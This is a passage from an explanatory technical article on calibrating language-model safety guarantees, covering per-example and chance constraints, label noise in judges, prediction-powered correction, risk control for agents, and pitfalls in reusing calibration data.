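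One test used a model that ranks passages by relevance and limited how close a wrong passage's score could come to the right one's. Tightening the limit on the average did not remove the long tail of large violations. Raising a fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but hardly affected the largest ones. The table gives the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples for each of the three tasks, which use different scales.

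| Task | Limit on the average | Limit on every example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking passages | 120 | 2.4 |
| Deciding when to call a tool | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the safety test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the individual limits refused all the harmful test prompts. Its helpfulness, measured by how often a judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model, fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the other methods that refused all the harmful prompts. The limits may be impossible to meet for some examples, so Hounie and colleagues also tested a version that can exceed them with a penalty. It preserved more of the model's original behaviour but refused fewer harmful requests. All the models had no more than about 7 billion parameters, and neither version guarantees that the limits hold on new requests.

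A chance constraint is less strict because it only limits how many examples may exceed a threshold. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses one to preserve a model's safety during later fine-tuning. It measures the drop in the model's likelihood of giving a known safe answer, and allows this drop to exceed a set amount on at most a share α of safety examples. An average can hide such failures. If the acceptable drop is 0.1, and 5% of examples drop by 0.2 while the rest don't change, the average drop is only 0.01.

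The method checks each training step and removes just enough of it to satisfy the constraint. It was tested by fine-tuning models on data that contained many harmful examples. For Qwen-3.5-4B on school mathematics, ordinary training raised the share of harmful answers from 35% to 64% and accuracy from 17% to 63%. With the constraint, the share of harmful answers rose only to 36%, but accuracy reached only 27%. Each training step also took about twice as long.

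The evidence that this method controls the worst cases is mixed. On a larger Qwen model, the harm score that 90% of answers stayed below rose slightly on all three tasks, and a simpler method kept it lower. The constraint also only preserves the starting level of safety, which is inadequate for a model that already answers 35% of harmful prompts unsafely.

### Labels that miss the harm

A calibration guarantee applies to the loss computed from the labels. If the labels are wrong, the threshold can keep the measured loss within budget while the true rate of harm is much higher or lower.

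Random mistakes usually make the system too cautious. Suppose the true error rate among released answers is *e*, and the labeller marks a random share η of them wrongly. The measured error rate is then

$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta .$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a true error rate of 2% looks like 11.6%, and even a system that makes no errors appears to be wrong 10% of the time. A system with a 10% error budget can then release very few answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels reduced the share of questions answered from 85% to 8.5%. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrated language models that judge other models' answers, and found that many of these judges gave almost no verdicts when 20% of the labels were wrong.

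Random labelling errors made the systems in both papers more cautious, which the papers present as a safe way to fail, but consistent errors can make a system less cautious. If labellers miss half of all harmful answers, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not reveal the problem. *IntroConformal* (2026) warns that biased labels could lead to a threshold that is too loose.

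Automatic judges are especially likely to make consistent mistakes. A judge may miss politely worded harm, or barely respond to an important change, as GPT-4o-mini did when the penalty for harm changed. Rule-based checks can also miss harm. The hospital's software might verify doses and drug interactions and still pass an answer that tells a frightened patient not to seek help. Khosravi and Huo state that their guarantee covers only what the automatic check measures and that other harms need separate safeguards.

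An operator can correct a judge with a smaller set of human labels. The judge rates *N* answers, people label *n* others that the judge has also rated, and the operator estimates the harm rate as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{judge}_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\text{human}_i - \text{judge}_i\big) .$$

Suppose the judge marks 1.5% of 10,000 answers as harmful. In another 500 answers, people find 15 harmful ones, and the judge marks only eight of them. The correction of 7/500, or 1.4 percentage points, raises the estimated rate to 2.9%, so a tutor that seemed to be within its 2% budget may well be over it.

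This estimate has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the 500 human labels alone. Using the judge therefore gives about the same precision as doubling the number of human labels. The gain would be larger if the judge agreed with people more often. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses this correction to choose thresholds and allows for the uncertainty in both terms. The human-labelled answers must be a random sample of the traffic, and the correction cannot fix mistakes in the human labels.

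A judge can also decline to rate difficult cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge on human labels to limit its rate of wrong verdicts. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still unsure, the system flags the case for human review. The experiments did not include the human review, so an operator would have to add its cost to the reported results.

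### Free text, conversations and agents

Conformal Arbitrage needs a list of possible answers, which open-ended writing does not provide. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) addresses this by calibrating on the claims within an answer. A model writes many answers, a scorer rates each claim in them, and a threshold determines which answers the system may use. After people fact-check a calibration set, the method limits the expected factual error on new requests.

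The guarantee holds for one way of choosing among a finite number of sampled answers, and it holds exactly or approximately for some others. A claim-level budget suits accuracy better than harm. Instructions for a crime can consist entirely of true statements, so the operator still needs a loss measured on the whole answer.

In a conversation, each turn depends on earlier ones, so the turns are not exchangeable. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) treats each whole dialogue as one example with one loss. This restores the guarantee if the dialogues are exchangeable, but an operator with 1,000 labelled turns from 50 dialogues then has only 50 examples. At the tutor's 2% budget, conformal risk control would allow no failures in any of them.

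Agents that carry out long tasks need the same treatment, because small risks add up over the steps. A 20-step task stays at 2% risk only if each step's risk is about 0.1%. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) therefore calibrates on complete runs and decides whether to accept each one. It requires runs to be exchangeable, but not the steps within a run. It also measures risk during the run, because a final answer can look acceptable even if the agent relied on a bad source or misused a tool.

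Rejecting a finished run does not undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or changing a prescription. A system that intervenes during the task avoids this problem, but each intervention changes the steps that follow, so the operator may have to rerun the calibration tasks at every candidate threshold to find out what would have happened.

Other methods control individual actions. *CORA* (2026) calibrates phone-operating agents against a budget for the share of executed actions that are harmful. This suits short tasks, but at a rate of 1%, a task of 100 actions will include one harmful action on average. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a system that hands difficult steps from a small model to a larger one. The system adjusts its confidence scores to be accurate on average, but the paper states that this does not limit errors in use, because nobody has checked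 that the steps are exchangeable.

### Reusing calibration data

Labels are expensive, so an operator will want to reuse the same calibration set when the budget or the model changes. Changing the budget this way can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the hospital calibrates at 6%, finds that it defers too many cases, and moves to 8% because the results look much better there. Part of the improvement may be luck in this calibration set, and the hospital has chosen the budget that benefits from it. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) shows that choosing α after seeing the data can lead to a serious loss of control over risk. It offers guarantees that allow for such choices but require a larger safety margin.

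If the operator can list the possible budgets in advance, the Bonferroni correction is enough to let them choose any of those budgets after seeing the results. With five possible budgets and 400 examples, the exact binomial bound then permits 27 losses at a budget of 10%, compared with 31 without the correction.

Splitting the data lets the operator choose freely among settings. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one part to show the operator the available trade-offs and another to evaluate the chosen one. Splitting 400 examples in half leaves 200 for the final test, on which the exact binomial bound allows 14 losses, or 7%, compared with 7.75% on the full set. If the setting fails, trying another on the same 200 examples would again mean using the same data to choose a setting and to test it.

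Many operators will also add labels and recalculate the threshold every week. The ordinary guarantee covers only one calculation, and repeating it makes it more likely that a bad threshold passes. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides a stricter guarantee that stays valid as the calibration set grows.

A new model requires a new threshold even if it is more accurate. *Continual Calibration* (2026) tested three families of language models as they learned new tasks, and found that the old threshold could stop working before accuracy fell. The threshold can be recalculated by storing labelled examples from each task and running them through the updated model, which requires no extra training. Correct answers to quiz questions can be reused, but people have to rate the new model's replies because ratings of the old model's replies don't apply to them.

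The stored examples must also not be used for training. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) notes that a score fitted to earlier calibration cases can give those cases unusually good values. An operator who fine-tunes a model on its past mistakes should therefore not use those mistakes to set the next threshold.

Recalibration can also change individual decisions while the overall rate stays the same. *Coverage Hides Churn* (2026) studied image classifiers that return a set of likely labels, and added new labels to the list of possible ones. Recalibrating restored the guarantee but changed at least one decision about an old label on 53% to 90% of new images. Giving each label its own score and threshold prevents this, but every label then needs its own calibration examples. In the hospital, a question that the assistant answered on Monday could similarly go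 to a pharmacist on Tuesday, even though the error rate is unchanged. Before switching, the operator can run recent requests through both versions and count how many would be routed differently.
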